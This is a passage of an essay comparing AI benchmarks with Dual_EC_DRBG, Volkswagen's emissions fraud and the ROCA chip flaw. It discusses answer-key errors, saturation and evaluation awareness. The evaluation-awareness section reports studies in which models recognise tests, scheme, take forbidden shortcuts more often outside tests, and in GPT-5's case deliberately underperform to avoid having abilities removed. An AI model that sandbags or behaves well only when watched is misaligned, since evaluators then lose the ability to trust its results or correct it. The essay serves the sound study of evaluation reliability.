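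NIST gives equal weight to two kinds of error, rejecting a correct set of variants and accepting an incorrect one. If the score is a plain average of the two rates, tossing a coin would score 50%, as would always answering yes. A model can score reliably below 50% only if its answers tend to be the opposite of the official ones. The model may have consistently misread the images, as vision models sometimes do, but the instructions could also be confusing, or some of the official answers could be wrong.

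If the benchmark were public, a geneticist could look at twenty of the images and might well find the reason, but only NIST and the organisation that supplied the data can see them. Outsiders can read the test plan and scoring method, but they can't try similar images on the same model because NIST hasn't named it. According to the road map, future results will include names. The road map gives an email address for questions but no procedure for disputing an answer key, correcting old scores or retiring a test.

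AITE is still very small. Its evaluation period began in August, and its results page lists only the example model. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones and that its reports don't endorse any product. These warnings are correct, but NIST's name will still impress buyers who don't read them.

NIST could keep test data hidden and still allow more scrutiny. The simplest step is to publish a few sample questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommended this after comparing three developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge and finding that the industry was weak at providing samples. Samples show what a test is like and how hard it is, but not how many of its answers are wrong, because whoever picks them will naturally choose good ones.

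Another option is to publish old questions once new ones replace them, so that outsiders can audit past scores. NIST could do this when it adds the harder tasks it plans to introduce as models improve. Some data suppliers would refuse, since AITE exists partly for data that its owners don't want to distribute.

For those datasets, NIST could ask an independent expert to check a random sample in confidence and then publish the number of errors. The check need not be expensive. If 6.5% of the answers were wrong, as in MMLU, an expert who checked 100 questions would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% were wrong, the expert would need to check about 300 questions for a 95% chance.

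## Where does the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG fail?

AI benchmarks resemble Dual_EC_DRBG in how institutions handle them, but their flaws are mostly different. Like the generator, they are endorsed by several bodies, most of their users never chose them, and nobody has the job of removing them. But the generator's designer probably planted its flaw, which never changed. Benchmark faults are mostly mistakes, and benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Many models can also tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's emissions software is a better comparison for models that recognize tests, and a 2017 flaw in security chips is a better one for ordinary mistakes.

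| Feature | Dual_EC_DRBG | AI benchmarks | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Probably sabotage by the designer | Mostly error, neglect or self-interest | Only for the bodies that approved it |
| Kind of object | A working part of the product | A measurement of the product | Partly |
| Change over time | The flaw was there from the start | Tests wear out as models improve | No |
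| Authority | One dominant body | Several weaker ones | Partly |
| Reaction to a test | None | Models often recognise tests | No |
| Endorsements, defaults and slow withdrawal | All three kept it in use | All three occur, usually with less legal force | Yes |

### Sabotage and honest mistakes

The published audits of MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and the agent benchmarks found careless copying, overly narrow tests and scoring programs that a useless agent could satisfy, but none found a fault that someone had planted. Some companies gained from a weakness in Chatbot Arena by publishing only their best scores, but Arena's rules allowed this.

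This difference matters because a saboteur hides the flaw and then defends it. An expert who checks 100 MMLU questions will almost certainly find mistakes. Someone who checked the output of Dual_EC_DRBG could have found its slight bias, but never the secret number. The NSA also reportedly stopped Don Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q, while whoever carelessly copied a chemistry question has no comparable reason to silence anyone.

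On the other hand, the people who approved Dual_EC_DRBG don't seem to have been saboteurs. NIST's editors trusted a partner, had no expert of their own and were short of time, and a committee could approve a bad benchmark for the same reasons. The audits are also weak evidence that nobody has ever sabotaged a benchmark, since auditors find the most obvious faults. Before 2013, many people could reasonably have thought the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG was an honest mistake.

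Whether a flaw is deliberate therefore makes little difference to how a bad method gets approved, but it greatly affects how hard the flaw is to find afterwards. For a typical benchmark, checking for mistakes is more useful than looking for people who might have planted a flaw.

### A component and a measuring instrument

A bad benchmark does harm only if it changes a decision. The faulty checks in the hypothetical benchmark of 200 buggy programs mattered because they lowered a model's score from 62% to 52%, below the company's 60% threshold for extra safeguards. If the threshold had been 40% or 80%, the company's decision would have been the same. Dual_EC_DRBG weakened every connection that relied on it, regardless of what anyone decided, although only someone with the secret number could exploit the weakness.

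The best reply is that a benchmark's faults can end up in a model if developers train it on tasks that resemble the test. For example, τ-bench counted doing nothing as success on impossible tasks, so a customer service agent trained on tasks scored the same way might well learn to do nothing. A wrong release decision can also affect everyone who uses the model, while an eavesdropper has to choose whose traffic to read.

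Both points show that a bad benchmark can do serious harm, but they don't make it a back door. Replacing the generator in a product removes the weakness from all its future traffic, while a new benchmark can make a model safer only after someone retests the model and acts on the result.

### Benchmarks wear out

Dual_EC_DRBG was as flawed when NIST published it as when NIST withdrew it, so a correct decision about it in 2006 would still be correct now. But a benchmark can be sound when it appears and useless within months. The three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, show how fast this can happen.

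| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (winner of a 2020 contest) | 96.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, by March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, by March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard setup, September 2026) |

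The early results come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the Gemini scores from a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Contest entries use far less computing power than commercial models, so the first two rows exaggerate the pace somewhat. But scores within the contest rose almost as steeply. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

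Even the people who build these tests struggle to predict how long they will last. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, had expected leading models to take about a year to saturate ARC-AGI-3, according to a remark quoted below a Hacker News comment by intenex. They took about six months. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, the security benchmark ExploitBench, and the hardest part of FrontierMath.

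A rising score can mean that models have got better at the task, had more practice at the test, or both. The first two versions of ARC-AGI used hidden questions and made every task different to prevent memorisation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, believes that developers got around this, "either incidentally or intentionally", by training their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score.

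The success on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like real ability. Every game is new to the player, and ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If the model has mastered the task, the benchmark worked as intended and nobody made a mistake. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG has no comparable case.

A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues classed 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend across ages was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

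Cryptographic methods can also weaken over time. DES became easier to break as computers got faster, and researchers found an attack on SIKE years after its designers submitted it. Dual_EC_DRBG is the wrong example of this weakening. DES was a federal standard for decades, so NIST developed its habits in a field where people usually have years to notice that a method is failing.

### One dominant body or several weak ones

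No organization has the standing in AI that NIST has in cryptography, and most endorsements of AI tests have little or no legal force. RSA relayed NIST's advice against Dual_EC_DRBG within two weeks, whereas OpenAI could only ask other developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified.

Having several bodies that recommend benchmarks doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because one bad decision can still spread through all of them. X9, ISO and NIST all approved Dual_EC_DRBG, working from essentially the same text. Similarly, if several AI bodies recommended the same public benchmark because it came with the same toolkit, they would give no more protection than one.

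Weak authority is also a disadvantage when a test turns out to be bad. NIST took six years to act, but its decision then settled the matter for almost everyone. No similar decision ends the use of a flawed AI benchmark, which fades only as evaluators lose interest, and some evaluators never do. The comparison with NIST would therefore lead readers to overestimate how far a single endorsement of an AI test can spread and underestimate how long the test can stay in use.

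### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often recognise an evaluation from its content, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas a random number generator cannot detect that a laboratory is testing it. The closest parallel in the Dual_EC_DRBG case was OpenSSL's test mode, which skipped the step containing a bug, but programmers had written that mode for an innocent reason.

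*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a genuine need, then calculated how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

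A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues build on, found scores of up to 83% overall and 95% for agents. Those scores aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' because the two studies used different records and questions, and both can affect the results. Questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by as much as eight percentage points, and all the models tended to rate records written by Claude as more like real use.

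A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, assuming the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. But there is evidence that models notice tests without being asked. In 2025 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. While Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80%.

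A model's output doesn't always show that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them. Anthropic did a similar analysis of Claude Mythos Preview and, according to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. In 6.5% of single turns, the awareness appeared only in the model's internal activity, compared with 0.8% where it appeared only in the output, so an evaluator who only read the transcripts would have missed most of it.

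The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, but that this had "shown only modest behavioral effects" so far. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* is more worrying because it reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in tests to avoid having abilities removed. Other researchers have found that altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour.

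Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 80% of tasks correctly in both evaluation and real use. It will take shortcuts in 2.8% of tasks in the evaluation and 8.2% in real use, almost three times the rate. Adding more tasks to the evaluation would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 8.2%.

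Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't say whether the score is too good or too bad.

Some developers now limit what they conclude from such tests. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often recognised them. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It said that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.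 The warning applies to OpenAI's headline result, in which the model never went beyond its authorised target.

In some recent coding tests built to resemble ordinary programming sessions, models did little better than chance at telling the tests from real use. But evaluators have to check again whether each new model can tell the difference, while NIST's laboratories never had to check whether a random number generator could detect that it was being tested.

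### Volkswagen's emissions software

Carmakers need a certificate of conformity from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. According to an EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These closely matched the official test procedure.

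On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of vehicles at about 590,000, from the 2009 to 2016 model years.

The EPA's routine checks of cars already on the road had shown no problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels, including a Jetta and a Passat, in ordinary driving. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates their analysis to 2014. It raised questions that led the EPA and California's regulator to investigate. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, only after the two agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.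 By then it had been selling such cars for about seven model years.

The emissions test is a much closer parallel to evaluation awareness than Dual_EC_DRBG is. It accurately measured what the car emitted in the laboratory, just as a safety benchmark may accurately record what a model does in a test. The error was assuming that the product would behave the same way elsewhere, and nobody could have found that error by checking the instruments more carefully.

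The comparison fails on intent. Volkswagen's software was a deliberate fraud, and the company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. AI developers have been publishing evidence of evaluation awareness in their own models, and Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 came to reason about tests through training meant only to improve its abilities. A model's response to a suspected test is also less predictable than a car's two fixed modes, which an engineer could find in its code, and the model's developer may not know what that response is.

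The researchers could drive an ordinary car on an ordinary road, an advantage most AI evaluators don't have. Outsiders can use a released model, but they can't observe how it behaves with other customers, because those conversations are private.

### ROCA, a flaw in certified chips

In October 2017 researchers announced that a code library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and Infineon's library chose primes with a structure that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a common key length and less than $100 for a shorter one.

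The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. Some had passed validation under FIPS 140-2, the standard that Larkfield's hypothetical software had to meet, and some held a high rating under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. The affected products included electronic identity documents. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or even a thousand times higher.

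RSA Security, which had made Dual_EC_DRBG its default, partly defended Infineon. RSA's *ROCA: Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) called the mathematical flaw subtle and said researchers had discovered it only recently. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) was more critical and suggested that Infineon had taken shortcuts in its random number generator. It was wrong about the generator, because Nemec and colleagues say the flaw did not depend on a faulty one, but a shortcut in choosing the primes is a plausible explanation.

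The flaw was very probably an honest mistake. Nobody seems to have produced evidence of sabotage, and an intelligence agency would have had little reason to plant a weakness that anyone with a public key and some computing power could use. In contrast, only someone with the secret number could use the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG.

The researchers found the flaw by examining many keys generated by smartcards, without taking the chips apart. They told Infineon on 1 February 2017, within days of the discovery, and published eight and a half months later. By then Microsoft, Google and other large companies had released updates. NIST, by contrast, did not advise against Dual_EC_DRBG until six years after the public warning.

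Much of this difference probably comes from what critics could prove. Nemec and colleagues could break a real key, so nobody had to judge Infineon's honesty. Shumow and Ferguson could break the generator only with constants they had chosen themselves. Critics of a public benchmark can often prove their case too. MMLU's errors were just as easy to demonstrate, yet its original version is still uncorrected. Infineon and its customers, however, also had products to repair and buyers to answer to.

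### Which case fits which problem

| Case | What authorities approved | What the test missed | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A method of generating random numbers | A possible back door in the specification itself | Members of the standards committee privately, then Microsoft researchers in public | 14 months from publication to the public warning, then six years until NIST advised against it |
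| Volkswagen | Diesel cars, through EPA certificates | Different behaviour outside the test | University researchers working for a non-profit | About seven model years |
| ROCA | Security chips, under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria | A pattern in the keys | Researchers from two universities and a small company | At least four years to discovery, then eight and a half months until publication |

ROCA is a more useful comparison than Dual_EC_DRBG for wrong answer keys and faulty scoring programs. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the better precedent for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. None of these three cases involves a test that was sound at first but became inadequate over time. The closest match for that in cryptography is the slow decline of DES.

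Dual_EC_DRBG is still the best example of how institutions rely on each other's endorsements. Neither Volkswagen nor Infineon needed one government agency to vouch for its design to another. An AI benchmark can gather endorsements as the generator did, when a toolkit includes it, a company cites it, and a government guide then refers to both.

The comparison is closest where the test is secret. An outsider who suspects a mistake in the NSA's classified hacking tests can't point to a bad question, as a critic of MMLU can, or break a key, as Nemec and colleagues did. The outsider would have to rely on the NSA for evidence against its own test. NIST left Schneier in the same position when he asked about P and Q in 2007.
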